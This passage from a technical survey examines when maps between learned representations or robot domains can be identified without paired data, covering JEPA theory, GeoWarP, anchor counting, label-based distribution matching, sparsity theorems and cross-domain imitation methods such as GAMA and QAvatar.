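Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similar geometry from shared coordinates. They trained a linear readout to recover an abstract symbol from sentences in one language, then applied it unchanged to the other. The readout transferred only if the training data included enough sentences that mixed the two languages, and the amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing. Without mixed sentences, the two languages became geometrically similar but the readout never transferred. Because the readout stayed fixed, the test doesn't show whether someone could later use the shapes of the two point clouds to find a rotation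 that aligns them.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a stronger result for a different kind of model. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give two views of the same thing nearby embeddings, while an extra term stops all embeddings from collapsing to one point. The theorem makes these assumptions:

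- The world has finitely many states, and each modality m records them through a function g_m that never gives two states the same observation.
- Every modality trains on views that link the same states equally often.
- Training reaches an exact optimum, and that optimum is unique up to rotation.

There is then one embedding h of the world such that every modality's encoder f_m satisfies

f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z) for every state z,

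where Q_m is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The proof is short. Since g_m only renames the states, all modalities face the same training problem under different names and therefore have the same solutions. If the modalities link somewhat different states, a further theorem bounds how far apart their embeddings can be, for a family of objectives that Balestriero and LeCun can solve exactly.

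The theorem guarantees that the models are similar, but not that the rotation between them can be found from unpaired data. Suppose a JEPA is trained on a random walk in the five-cell corridor, treats successive positions as two views of the same thing, and embeds each cell as a single number. In the exactly solvable case, the optimum puts cells 1 to 5 at 1.345, 0.831, 0, −0.831 and −1.345, or at the same numbers with the signs reversed. Two such models have the same distances between cells and a CKA of 1. But both signs give the same set of five numbers, so the unlabelled numbers don't show which end is cell 1. The theorem also doesn't resolve the ambiguity from any other automorphism, which here means a rearrangement of the states that preserves how often they occur and how often the views link them.

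Balestriero and LeCun find that even ideal training on next-token prediction, the usual objective of language models, fixes the embeddings only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others, which can change which points are closest to each other. For example, (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2) is, but tripling the first coordinate moves it to (3, 0) and leaves (0, 2) in place, so (0, 2) becomes the closer point. Ideal training therefore does not guarantee that two language models will give the same input the same neighbours.

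The theory also predicts that a text encoder will align better with vision if its two views are separate descriptions of one scene, because the descriptions share the scene but not the wording. In the experiments, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for alignment with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154, and a small next-token model trained on the same texts as the JEPA scored 0.111.

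However, these encoders were not fully isolated from images. Grouping the texts required knowing which ones described the same scene, and an image captioner had written two of the three texts for each image. In a smaller comparison that replaced the captioner's texts with a text-only paraphrase, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The benchmark also uses ten neighbours out of 1,024, so by Koepke's argument it mainly tests broad categories.

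### From similarity to a recovered pairing

Koepke and colleagues objected that matching without pairs worked only in restricted settings, such as sets of class names. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) takes up the harder task of matching individual images and captions. Its co-author Phillip Isola also co-wrote the original hypothesis. The paper's method, GeoWarP, starts from mini-vec2vec's cluster matching, using CKA as the score, and then refines the rotation.

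The reported score is the share of candidates that end up closer to an item than its true partner does, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one. The average over 21 combinations of vision and language models was 0.154, meaning that about 154 out of 1,000 candidates would rank above the true partner. CLIP, which trained on 400 million image–text pairs, scored 0.0006. The recovered map nevertheless labelled 47.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%. With images and captions from different collections, the average score across the 21 combinations rose only to 0.236.

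Balestriero and LeCun ran GeoWarP with DINOv2 and several text encoders, again without pairs:

| Text encoder | Share ranked above the true partner | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, separate descriptions of a scene | 0.018 | 86.0% |
| JEPA, two maskings of one text | 0.026 | 78.1% |
| Next-token model, same texts | 0.287 | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 83.4% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 84.0% |

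With 40,504 candidates in the test, a value of 0.018 means that about 730 ranked above the true partner on average. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because many captions of surfers suit many photographs of surfers. Even a rotation fitted to all 82,783 training pairs left roughly 80 to 200 candidates ahead of the true partner. In a test with 1,000 images, the best JEPA ranked the correct caption first for 16.4% of them, compared with at most 0.3% for the other kinds of encoder.

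The similarity between two spaces is a good guide to whether they can be matched. Across seven scientific domains, similarity, as measured by CKA, explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's success. But computing CKA requires known pairs, and according to the GeoWarP paper, there is not yet a reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough.

Matching accuracy also depends on the measure used. When Schnaus and colleagues matched CIFAR-10 classes using DINOv2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, accuracy was 69.5% with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, 63.5% with CKA and 59.0% with shared neighbours.

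### A high average and a wrong match where it counts

All these scores are averages over many items, but a goal may depend on only a few. Suppose two household models each represent the same 1,000 situations, including "stove on" and "stove off", and we compare their lists of ten nearest neighbours. For the other 998 situations, both models give the same lists, and each list contains both stove situations or neither. The two stove situations are neighbours of each other and share eight more neighbours, so they differ only in their tenth. In one model, the tenth neighbour is "alarm sounding" for "stove on" and "kettle cold" for "stove off", and in the other model these are swapped.

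Under the correct pairing, 998 situations share all ten neighbours and two share nine, so the score is 0.9998. If we exchange "stove on" and "stove off", all 1,000 situations share all ten neighbours and the score is 1. A search for the highest score would therefore return the pairing with the exchange, which matches 99.8% of the situations correctly but turns the goal "keep the stove off" into "keep the stove on".

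The disagreement that causes this error is tiny compared with what researchers have measured between vision and language, where most of a typical item's ten neighbours differ. Schnaus and colleagues found that agreement fell steadily as they shuffled more pairs, but this gives little reassurance because a random shuffle mostly exchanges unrelated items, which is much easier to detect than an exchange of close ones such as cat and dog.

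A correct pairing can also omit information needed for the goal. Balestriero and LeCun's theory treats a photograph's viewpoint as a nuisance because no caption determines it, and the ideal encoder discards it. They point out that a model that acts through a camera must still track its viewpoint. If a robot is told to approach a door from the left, an embedding that contains only what photographs and captions share may not record which side is the left.

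## How a few known pairs or labels remove the ambiguity

When structure alone can't distinguish between several maps, identifying the intended one requires information that directly links the two domains. The simplest kind is an anchor, a known matching pair. Suppose g is the intended map and the anchor is the pair (x₀, g(x₀)). Another map g∘m, where m is an automorphism, fits this pair only if g(m(x₀)) = g(x₀). Because g is invertible, that means m(x₀) = x₀. The anchor therefore rules out exactly the automorphisms that move x₀.

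If a domain has finitely many automorphisms, the number consistent with a known pair for x₀ is the total divided by the number of places to which they can send x₀. An item is therefore a better anchor the more places the automorphisms can send it, and it is useless if they all leave it fixed.

### Counting anchors

In the five-cell corridor, the only alternative to the intended map is its mirror image. Both maps match cell 3 with C, so knowing that pair doesn't help to distinguish them. They differ on every other cell, so any other known pair, such as 2 with B, is enough to identify the intended map.

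Ten interchangeable classes have 10! possible assignments. Anchoring one class leaves 9! = 362,880 and anchoring a second leaves 8! = 40,320. Identifying the assignment takes nine anchors, because with fewer, at least two classes can still be swapped.

The number of anchors needed to determine an isometry depends on the dimension. In the plane, one anchor leaves every rotation about it and every reflection across a line through it. A second anchor leaves only the reflection across the line through both, and a third one off that line removes this reflection too. In d dimensions, d anchors in general position, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the others, leave one reflection, and d + 1 leave none. The orthogonal maps between word embeddings fix the origin, which counts as one anchor, so 300 pairs in general position determine such a map in 300 dimensions. Far fewer can be enough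 in practice, because the uneven shape of the word cloud rules out most rotations.

Distribution matching is harder to repair with known pairs. If points are spread evenly over a square and the learner has any finite number of known pairs, or anchors, some small disc contains none of the anchor points. A map can swirl this disc, turning each ring inside by its own angle while the edge stays still. The swirl preserves areas, and therefore the distribution, and it leaves every anchor in place. Infinitely many swirls do this, so anchors alone can't identify the intended map. The learner also needs labels on many more items or a restriction on the map.

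### Matching several distributions at once

Labels that apply in both domains are often easier to get than pairs. A shop may know which sketches and photographs show boots without knowing which sketch and photograph show the same boot. Shrestha and Fu use such labels in diversified distribution matching. The method trains a single translator but gives each label its own discriminator, so translated sketches of boots must match photographs of boots in distribution, and likewise for sandals. Users need the labels only during training.

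An automorphism of one distribution is unlikely to preserve another as well. Consider two bell curves of equal width on a line, centred at 0 and at 3. Reflecting the line about either centre preserves the curve centred there, but the only continuous invertible map that preserves both curves is the identity.

Their condition for a unique solution, the sufficiently diverse condition, concerns pairs of regions. For any two separate regions A and B of the source domain, each open and in one piece, at least one label must give them different probabilities:

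P(A | u) ≠ P(B | u) for some label u.

To see why this is enough, suppose some automorphism m preserves the distribution for every label and moves a point x. Take a region A around x small enough not to overlap its image B = m(A). Then A and B have the same probability under every label, which contradicts the condition.

A short calculation shows how much information labels provide. If m is smooth and p_i is the density of items with label i, then p_i(m(x)) · |det J(x)| = p_i(x), where J is the matrix of m's partial derivatives. The determinant is the same for every label, so dividing the equation for label i by the one for label j gives

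p_i(m(x)) / p_j(m(x)) = p_i(x) / p_j(x).

A rival map can exchange an item only with items that have the same ratios between their label densities. On the line, the ratio of the two bell curves rises steadily from left to right, so no two points share a ratio and two labels are enough. In the plane, two round bell curves of equal width have the same ratio at any point and at its reflection across the line through their centres. This reflection leaves both curves unchanged, so two labels cannot rule it out.

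More labels usually help. Shrestha and Fu prove that if each pair of label distributions fails the condition with probability at most ρ, then with I labels the intended map is the only solution with probability at least

1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2).

With ρ = 0.5 and four labels, there are six pairs and the probability is at least 98.4%. This bound assumes that the pairs fail independently, which they may not. For example, four round bell curves with their centres on one line are all symmetric under the same reflection, so all six pairs fail together. A second theorem bounds the translation error when the condition fails only in some regions. If those regions are at most r across, the error is at most 2rL, where L is the largest factor by which the intended map stretches distances.

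The ratio argument also implies that labels can leave some ambiguity. If the labels are digit classes and every image clearly belongs to one class, all 7s have the same ratios. With these labels, a rival map can't turn a 7 into a 3, but it can still swap one person's 7 with another's.

In the experiments, the labels were digit classes, four types of footwear, and four attributes of faces (male, female, black hair and other hair). CLIP assigned the face attributes automatically. On sketches of shoes and rotated photographs, the perceptual distance to the true counterpart was 0.29, compared with 0.38 for the next best method, ZeroDIM, which had the same labels. So the labels alone do not explain the improvement. The faces had no true counterparts, and their reported scores measure only realism. Sex and hair colour divide faces into four groups, so if the method preserves a person's identity,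 this must be mostly due to the network's inductive biases.

### Labels and flow matching

Shrestha and Fu extended the method to flow matching in 2025. Adding up one loss per label was not enough, because a flow assigns only one velocity to each point at each moment. Two items that reach the same point at the same time must therefore move together from then on.

Suppose a red cluster should move from bottom left to top right while a blue one moves from top left to bottom right. Ordinary flow matching trains on straight paths, which cross halfway in this case. At the crossing, the network learns the average velocity, in which the upward and downward parts cancel. The learned flow then turns the red cluster back down to the blue one's destination, and the blue cluster back up to the red one's. The clusters are swapped even though the training loss included labels meant to prevent this.

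The remedy is to give each label its own curved path, which training can bend to avoid such crossings. Adding the losses together still fails on some runs, because training can lower the total by changing the paths without moving each group to the right place. Shrestha and Fu therefore fit a separate velocity field to each label's paths and require all these fields to agree with a single common one. Their practical version relies on label groups that don't overlap. This makes training easier, but by the ratio argument, labels help least within a group when the groups don't overlap.

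Stronger assumptions about how the data arise can replace both pairs and common labels. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, prove that a learner can separate content from style if the two are statistically independent and the style distributions differ enough between domains. The differences between domains then take the place of the labels described above.

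### One pair and a sparse map

The single-anchor theorem of Shrestha and colleagues instead restricts the map, specifically its Jacobian. This is the matrix whose entry in row i and column k measures how fast output i changes when input k changes. The entry is zero if input k has no effect on output i.

The theorem assumes that, for every input, some group of outputs has only that input in common. For example, if output 1 depends on inputs 1 and 2, output 2 on inputs 2 and 3, and output 3 on inputs 3 and 1, then outputs 1 and 3 have only input 1 in common. The other two inputs work the same way. If every output depended on every input, no such group would exist. Rotating an image by 90 degrees meets the condition because each output pixel depends on a single input pixel.

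Among all invertible maps that match the distributions and translate the anchor correctly, the method picks the one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries on average. The proof that this is the intended map has three steps:

1. **Sparsity.** An earlier theorem from independent component analysis implies that the learned map ĝ can differ from the intended map g only by reordering the source coordinates and altering each one separately. In symbols, ĝ⁻¹(g(x)) = h(Πx), where Π reorders the coordinates and h acts on them one at a time.
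2. **Distribution matching.** Each part of h must carry the distribution of one coordinate to that of another. In one dimension, at most two smooth maps can do this, one that keeps the order of the percentiles and one that reverses it. With D coordinates, this leaves at most D! × 2^D candidates.
3. **The anchor.** A wrong candidate survives only if it leaves the anchor in place. Reversing a coordinate fixes only its median, and reordering coordinates fixes only points at which two coordinates satisfy an exact equation. These points have probability zero, so a randomly drawn anchor eliminates every wrong candidate with probability one.

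The limit in step 2 is also the number of symmetries of a grid in D dimensions. In the last step, if points are spread evenly over a square with coordinates from −1 to 1, there are eight candidates. They send (0.3, 0.7) to eight different places, so a known pair at that point leaves only the identity. A pair at (0.5, 0.5) leaves the identity and the reflection that swaps the two coordinates, and a pair at the centre leaves all eight.

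The swirls from earlier show why the theorem needs sparsity. They keep the anchor fixed but make both outputs depend on both inputs inside the disc. If the intended map changes each coordinate separately, a swirled version has more non-zero entries, so the method rejects it.

Shrestha and colleagues point out that other conditions from independent component analysis, such as a Jacobian with orthogonal columns, could replace sparsity in the first step without changing the other two steps.

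### Why one pair can beat 362,880 permutations

The theorem assumes that the domain is in one piece without holes and that the maps are smooth. It therefore doesn't contradict the count for ten interchangeable classes, where one anchor leaves 362,880 assignments.

Suppose a single reading can fall in any of ten separate intervals of equal length, one for each class, and is spread evenly over them. Swapping intervals 3 and 7 by translation is smooth because the domain has no points between the intervals. The swap preserves the distribution, and its Jacobian has one entry, like that of the identity, so sparsity can't rule it out. The intervals can be permuted in any order, and each can be kept as is or reversed, which gives 10! × 2¹⁰ automorphisms. One anchor that isn't at the midpoint of its interval fixes where that interval goes and in which direction, but still leaves 9! × 2⁹, or about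 186 million, automorphisms.

If the gaps close and the ten intervals become one, any map that exchanges two of them is discontinuous. Only the identity and the reversal remain, and one anchor is enough to determine which is correct. In higher dimensions, a connected domain can still have smooth maps that exchange two classes. The sparsity condition excludes these maps unless they are reorderings or reversals of coordinates.

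It is less clear whether real images meet these assumptions. If hardly any images lie between a 2 and a 6, a steep but smooth map might swap the two classes with too little error for a discriminator to detect. The digit permutations that Moriakov and colleagues observed make this a serious possibility. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an exact pair.

### What one pair, and ten, achieved

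Counting the non-zero entries of a Jacobian takes too much computation for images, so Shrestha and colleagues slightly change a few randomly chosen inputs and penalise the total change in the output. They prove that the corresponding count is close to the true count when few inputs are changed at a time and each output depends on few inputs. Changing one pixel at a time gave worse translations of digits than changing 100 at once, even though it involves the least approximation, because the estimate was much noisier.

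They tested each ingredient separately on digits that had to be rotated by 90 degrees. The last row gives their result for the earlier label-based method.

| Training | Translation error |
|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 0.50 |
| With sparsity | 0.63 |
| With one anchor | 0.65 |
| With sparsity and one anchor | 0.20 |
| With digit labels on every image | 0.35 |

Neither ingredient helps without the other, as the theory predicts. The first three errors differ by about as much as errors vary from image to image, so their order means little. The label-based method kept the digits' identities but had a higher error than the single-anchor method. This fits the argument that class labels do not determine the pairing within a class, though the two methods differ in other ways.

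For sketches and rotated photographs of shoes, one pair was not enough. The perceptual distance was 0.400 with one pair, 0.390 with two, 0.379 with five and 0.320 with ten. StarGAN-v2 had reached 0.39 without any pairs, so the first two pairs brought no advantage over existing methods. Ten pairs came close to the 0.29 that the label-based method reached with a shoe type for every image. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian of the true map is only approximately sparse and that training doesn't find the exact optimum. Both explanations are plausible, and either would mean that the guarantee for one pair doesn't hold for images this complex.

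They also translated between measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility in 1,874 lung cancer cells. Their method matched cells more accurately than an earlier autoencoder. Again, a single pair helped substantially only when combined with sparsity.

### One expert trajectory for a new robot

In robotics, the extra information may be a demonstration in the new domain whose moments are not matched to moments in the old domain. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* introduces AdaptDICE, a method for a learner that has plenty of data from a source robot, some imperfect recordings from a target robot, and as few as one expert trajectory on the target.

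A discriminator first learns to tell the target expert's behaviour from the rest of the target data. Its output gives a pseudo-reward r, which is high for states and actions typical of the expert. The learner already has a function Q that estimates the long-term value of actions on the source robot. It then trains a state map g and an action map h, both from target to source, to minimise the average of

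| r(s, a) + γ Q(g(s′), h(s′, a′)) − Q(g(s), h(s, a)) |,

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the current policy takes there, and γ discounts the future. The error is small if the source robot's values, looked up through the maps, are consistent with what the target expert does.

Suppose the expert in the corridor walks to cell 1 and stays there, and the source values are highest at A. The mirror image translates cell 1 as E, where the source values are low, so the pseudo-reward and the values disagree. If the expert walked to cell 3 instead, the mirror image would cause no such disagreement, just as an anchor at cell 3 would not rule out the mirror image.

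The demonstration is weaker than a set of pairs, because the loss compares only values. Two source situations with the same value are interchangeable as far as it is concerned, even if they would differ in another task. (The position labels that Wang, Cao and colleagues used have a similar limit.)

AdaptDICE also limits the damage from a poor map. Its policy combines recommendations derived from the source robot's data with those derived from the target data, and it gives the source less weight when the source's estimates have larger errors. The method beat its baselines on simulated control and manipulation tasks, but because the policy can rely on target data, a good score does not establish that the maps are correct.

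### Using pairs to guide a whole matching

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Keypoint-Guided Optimal Transport*, use known pairs, which they call keypoints, to steer all the other matches. A constraint forces each keypoint to match its partner. Every other item gets a description based on its distances to the keypoints in its own domain. For item x and keypoint k_u, the entry is

R_u(x) = exp(−d(x, k_u)/τ) / Σ_v exp(−d(x, k_v)/τ),

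where τ controls how strongly the nearest keypoints dominate. An item close to the third keypoint, for instance, has most of its weight in the third entry.

These descriptions are comparable across domains because the keypoints correspond, even if the original measurements have nothing in common. The method then looks for the coupling that matches items with similar descriptions. This is a linear problem, so the solver can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, as it can with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. But the count for isometries still applies. With two keypoints in the plane, an item and its reflection across the line through the keypoints have identical descriptions.

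Gu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 31 kinds of office object. Different networks encoded the source and target images. Each class had one labelled target image, which they paired with the average of the source images in that class. They used the resulting matches to transfer the source labels and trained a classifier on the result.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled target images only | 60.6% |
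| Gromov-Wasserstein | 35.6% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein with keypoints forced to match | 60.8% |
| Keypoint guidance with raw distances | 64.9% |
| Keypoint guidance with R | 79.9% |

Plain Gromov-Wasserstein matching was much worse than ignoring the source images. Forcing the 31 pairs to match only brought accuracy back to the baseline, so most of the gain came from using the pairs to guide the matching of other items. Adding the Gromov-Wasserstein term to the full method did not help (79.6%). The best competing method designed for this task reached 76.1%.

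This test uses one keypoint per class, so it does not show how well the method works when some classes have no keypoint. Gu and colleagues note that keypoints give little guidance for items far from all of them.

### Wrong and uninformative anchors

Suppose someone wrongly tells the corridor learner that cell 1 corresponds to E. The mirror image is the only one-to-one map that fits this pair and preserves the dynamics, so the learner adopts the wrong map with zero loss. If the pair were 1 and B instead, no one-to-one map could do both, and the loss would stay above zero, which would at least reveal a problem.

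A mislabelled anchor is most dangerous when it is consistent with one of the domain's symmetries. With ten interchangeable classes, pairing class 3 with class 7 by mistake leaves 362,880 possible assignments, all wrong but with a perfect score. In the corridor, a second pair can expose a mistake, since pairing 1 with E contradicts pairing 2 with B. With interchangeable classes, further pairs expose the mistake only if two classes are given the same partner.

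Gu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong pairs by giving each class three labelled target images and replacing some of their source partners with the average of a wrong class. Accuracy was 87.6% with 1% of the pairs wrong, 86.2% with 20%, 79.3% with 40% and 69.2% with 50%. This tolerance probably depends on having several pairs per class and on errors that point in random directions. The classifier could also still learn from the target images' labels, which remained correct. A learner with a single pair lacks these protections, and the single-anchor theorem does not cover noisy pairs.

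Some correct anchors work better than others. In Gu and colleagues' test, accuracy ranged from 76.2% to 82.9% depending on which image in each class was labeled. On the source side, class averages worked better than randomly chosen images, and they worked better still when they included more images.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated their digit experiment with five different random anchors and shorter training. The error averaged 0.367 with a standard deviation of 0.094, which they consider limited sensitivity. That standard deviation is still about a quarter of the average, and five runs can't separate the effect of the anchor from other randomness in training. The error should depend somewhat on the anchor, because the guarantee excludes only anchors that a rival map leaves exactly in place. In the square, a pair at (0.50, 0.51) rules out the reflection that exchanges the coordinates, but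 the reflected point is only 0.014 away, so a small error in the pair or in training could hide the difference.

Random anchors are also unlikely to help when a rival map is wrong about only a few items. In the earlier example of two household models with 1,000 situations, the best-scoring map swaps "stove on" and "stove off" and gets the other 998 right. Anchors on those 998 don't correct the mistake. It would take 293 random anchors to have a better than even chance of including one of the two stove situations. A person who knew that the stove mattered could correct the map with one anchor.

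## How rewards and demonstrated tasks narrow the set of maps

A task demonstrated in both domains can partly replace an anchor. The demonstrations show what good behaviour looks like in each domain, though they don't match individual states, and a map that turns good behaviour into bad must be wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) work out which maps pass this test in *Cross Domain Imitation Learning*, the first version of their 2020 paper.

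### Maps that preserve optimal behaviour

Call a state and an action an optimal pair if some optimal policy reaches that state and takes that action there. A reduction from X to Y consists of a state map g and an action map h that meet three conditions:

- If g(s) and h(a) form an optimal pair in Y, then s and a form an optimal pair in X.
- Every state and action that appears in an optimal pair in Y is the translation of something in X.
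- The maps satisfy dynamics consistency at optimal pairs.

The first condition requires that whatever Y's expert would do is also good in X, because the agent in X takes its policy from Y. The third condition is weaker than full dynamics consistency because it doesn't cover bad actions. Two MDPs are alignable if a reduction exists in at least one direction.

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the agent can start anywhere and earns 1 for each step it spends in the goal cell. If the goal is cell 1, which is A in the second model, then moving left is optimal in every cell, and p is optimal in every state of the second model. The mirror image maps moving right to p, so it violates the first condition, which would require moving right to be optimal. The same condition rules out the collapse that sends every cell to A and both moves to p, even though that map had a dynamics loss of zero, so only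 the intended map is a reduction.

If the goal is cell 3, the middle cell, an optimal agent moves towards it from either side. Once there, it has to step off, and both directions are equally good. The mirror image maps each of these moves to another optimal move, so it is a reduction too.

Kim and colleagues write Γ for the set of all reductions between two MDPs. A learner with several tasks needs a map that is in Γ for every task. In the corridor, Γ contains two maps for the middle goal and one for the end goal, so the two tasks together leave only the intended map. Kim and colleagues compare adding tasks to adding training data in supervised learning, which leaves fewer models that fit the data but fail on new examples.

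An extra task helps only if it breaks a symmetry that the earlier tasks left in place. The tasks "reach the middle" and "reach either end" both reward mirrored cells equally, so a learner could master both and still choose the mirror-image map. For a robot arm that turns about a fixed pivot on a table, two goals that do not lie on one line through the pivot are needed to determine the map, as with anchors in the plane.

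### Learning the maps from demonstrations

Their algorithm, Generative Adversarial MDP Alignment (GAMA), receives demonstrations of several tasks from both domains. It knows which task each demonstration belongs to but not which moments correspond. For each task i, it first fits a policy π_i to Y's demonstrations. It then trains the state map g and an action map h′ from Y back to X to minimise

Σ_i ( E‖h′(π_i(g(s))) − a‖² + λ A_i ),

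where s and a come from X's demonstrations and λ is a weight. The first term asks the borrowed policy to choose the same action as X's demonstrator. For the second, A_i, a learned model of X's dynamics predicts the next state, and a separate discriminator for each task compares the translated step with real steps in Y.

Suppose the demonstrators walk to cell 1 and to A. The mirror image maps cell 4 to B, where π_i chooses p, which translates back as right. X's demonstrator goes left from cell 4, so the first term is positive and the mirror image scores worse. An agent that followed the mirrored policy would still look correct in Y, since its step from cell 4 to cell 5 translates as a step from B to A.

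Kim and colleagues compared some of the learned state maps with the true ones, a check that would reveal a swap. The average error was 0.057 between two pendulums, 0.178 between a pendulum and a cartpole, and 0.092 between two views of the same arm. The best alternative methods had errors of 0.72, 1.62 and 5.12, respectively.

The first of these results is better than the theory requires. Swinging a pendulum up from the left is as good as swinging it up from the right, so reversing the angle, speed and torque should also give a valid reduction. Training evidently did not produce this reversed map. The demonstrations may explain this, because an expert has to favour one side when the pendulum hangs straight down.

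They then tested the maps on new tasks. In one test, a two-link arm used demonstrations from a three-link arm. The maps had been learned from reaching for 12 goals near the middle of the room's walls, and the new goals were in the corners, as far from the old ones as possible. In another test, a learner that knew only how to reach for points had to write letters using demonstrations from an arm recorded from the opposite side. GAMA managed both without further training on the new task, and its translated demonstrations were about as useful as demonstrations on the learner's own body.

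*Cross-domain Imitation from Observations* (Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of tasks used to learn the map. More tasks generally improved performance on new ones, which the paper attributes to a smaller set of possible state maps. This fits the theory, but extra tasks also bring data from more parts of the state space, which could make the map more accurate even if the tasks ruled out no rival maps.

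Their method doesn't need the expert's actions and uses time to replace some of the missing information. They point out that a cycle-consistent map can send the beginning of a task in one domain to its end in the other, and back. To prevent this, they train a network in each domain to estimate how close a state is to completing the task, and they require a state and its translation to get similar estimates. The training target for a state t steps into a demonstration of length H is γ^(H−t), with γ between 0 and 1.

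Raychaudhuri and colleagues note that this estimate is a value function for a reward of 1 at the goal. In the corridor, a goal at cell 1 gives the five cells the values 1, γ, γ², γ³ and γ⁴, so each value identifies one cell. A goal at cell 3 gives γ², γ, 1, γ and γ², which do not rule out the mirror-image map.

Transfer from a four-legged ant to a cheetah scored 1.00 with the time estimate and 0.43 without it, where 1 is the expert's performance. Removing the estimate also raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.50. Runs that scored either 0 or 1 would produce about that spread, so training may have found a good map in some runs and a bad one in others.

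### What the identifiability theorem promises

Kim and colleagues prove that the learned maps form a reduction if the borrowed policy is optimal in X, its translated behaviour exactly matches that of Y's expert, and the action map does not merge any of Y's actions. The theorem also assumes finite spaces, deterministic dynamics and an expert that takes each optimal action some of the time. They call their assumptions weak, but one requires every policy to keep visiting every state. Even the corridor fails this, because an agent that always goes left stays in cell 1.

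The theorem guarantees a valid reduction for the training tasks, but it does not determine which one. A learner that has seen only the middle goal may return the mirror image, which fails when the goal moves to cell 1.

An asymmetric task can also allow several reductions if it covers too little of the domain. Suppose the agent always starts in cell 3 and walks to cell 1. It never visits cells 4 and 5, so a reduction may send each to either D or E, which makes four possible reductions. Only one of the four works for a later task that starts in cell 3 and ends in cell 5. Watahiki and colleagues state a similar condition for their shared-space method, which can handle new tasks as long as their states fall within the range covered during alignment.

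The theory connects old tasks to new ones by assuming that each old task shares a reduction with the new one. Kim and colleagues treat tasks related in this way as an equivalence class, but the relation isn't transitive. For example, one pair of tasks might reward cell 3 and C, a second cell 1 and A, and a third cell 1 and E. The first pair shares the intended map with the second and the mirror image with the third, but the second and third share no reduction. A learner trained on the first pair could therefore meet the assumption and still pick the wrong map for either of the others.

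### Judging a borrowed value function by its rewards

Chen and colleagues let the agent observe the target task's reward and use it to test the source's value function. Let Q be the source's estimate of long-term value, and let g and h now translate the target's states and actions into the source's. The cross-domain Bellman error for a step from s to s′ is

| Q(g(s), h(a)) − r(s, a) − γ E[Q(g(s′), h(a′))] |,

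where r is the target's reward, a′ is the policy's next action and γ discounts the future. AdaptDICE, described in the previous section, minimises nearly the same quantity but has to infer its reward from an expert trajectory.

Suppose the lettered corridor is the source, its goal is A, and γ is 0.9. The values of A to E are then 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56. Under the mirror image, an agent that follows the source's policy goes to cell 5 and stays there. The map gives cell 5 the value 10, which implies a reward of 1 at every step, but the agent receives no reward. The error is therefore 1 on each step there, whereas the intended map has no error anywhere under the policy it produces.

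Their system, QAvatar, also learns a value function for the target from scratch, and combines the two. If ε_src is the average error of the borrowed function and ε_tar that of the new one, the borrowed function gets the weight

α = ε_tar / (ε_src + ε_tar).

If the borrowed function has an error of 1 and the agent's own function has an error of 3, for example, the borrowed function gets a weight of 0.75 and the weighted average of the errors is 1.5. In general, this average is at most twice the smaller error, so a useless source can't do much damage once the agent has learned good values of its own.

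Chen and colleagues prove that after T updates, the average shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

(log|A| + 1) / (√T (1 − γ)) + C · (average of α ε_src + (1 − α) ε_tar),

where |A| is the number of actions. The first term shrinks with training, and the second depends on how good the two value functions are. The result assumes finite spaces and a starting distribution that includes every state and action. The constant C is very large, at least two billion for a task with 1,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99. The bound explains why the weighting is sensible, but it can't predict performance in practice.

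It also says nothing about whether the map is the intended one, since the loss, like AdaptDICE's, compares only values.

The table compares QAvatar with an agent that learned each task from scratch. The first two tasks test transfer between differently built versions of the same robot, the next two between different robot arms, and the last from a car to a legged robot.

| Task | Steps to threshold, QAvatar | Steps to threshold, from scratch | Final score, QAvatar | Final score, from scratch |
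|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 126,000 | 176,000 | 11,586 | 10,986 |
| Ant | 206,000 | 346,000 | 2,859 | 1,620 |
| Door opening | 48,000 | 98,000 | 217 | 95 |
| Table wiping | 72,000 | 98,000 | 77 | 48 |
| Navigation | 218,000 | 490,000 | 38.5 | 19.7 |

The final scores are averages over five runs. The difference on HalfCheetah is smaller than the variation between runs, and the door-opening score varied widely (standard deviation 131). QAvatar takes about twice as long to train for the same number of steps. It still learned reliably when the source was a hopping robot and the target was table wiping, two tasks with no obvious correspondence. This is good evidence for the weighting, but as with AdaptDICE, a high score doesn't have to come from a meaningful map.

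### When the reward is already the goal

In all of these experiments, the agent received the reward it was trying to earn, so the source did not have to specify the goal. The agent that started from scratch also reached all five thresholds, but it took 1.4 to 2.2 times as many steps. Transfer therefore reduced the experience needed, sometimes decisively. On one task with camera images, QAvatar succeeded where learning from scratch struggled.

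If the map is meant to carry a goal into a domain where nobody has yet stated it, using the target domain's reward to choose the map is circular, because whoever can supply that reward already has part of the goal in that domain's terms. The expert trajectory that AdaptDICE uses has the same problem, since it demonstrates the target task.

The circularity is only partial when the reward is known for only a few states. One visit to cell 5 that earns nothing rules out the mirror-image map, and the intended map then places the goal at cell 1, which the agent may never have visited. This still requires knowing that cell 5 is not the goal.

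Rewards for other tasks avoid this circularity. Suppose a user wants to carry the goal A into the numbered corridor and already knows that "reach B" corresponds to "reach cell 2". That correspondence rules out the mirror image, so the map sends A to cell 1 without the user having to specify the goal's location. A reward for running forwards would have corrected the walker that learned to run backwards, but that reward already specifies the goal. A task such as reaching for an object in front of the walker could settle the direction without a reward for running, but standing up or jumping on the spot could not, because neither distinguishes front from back.

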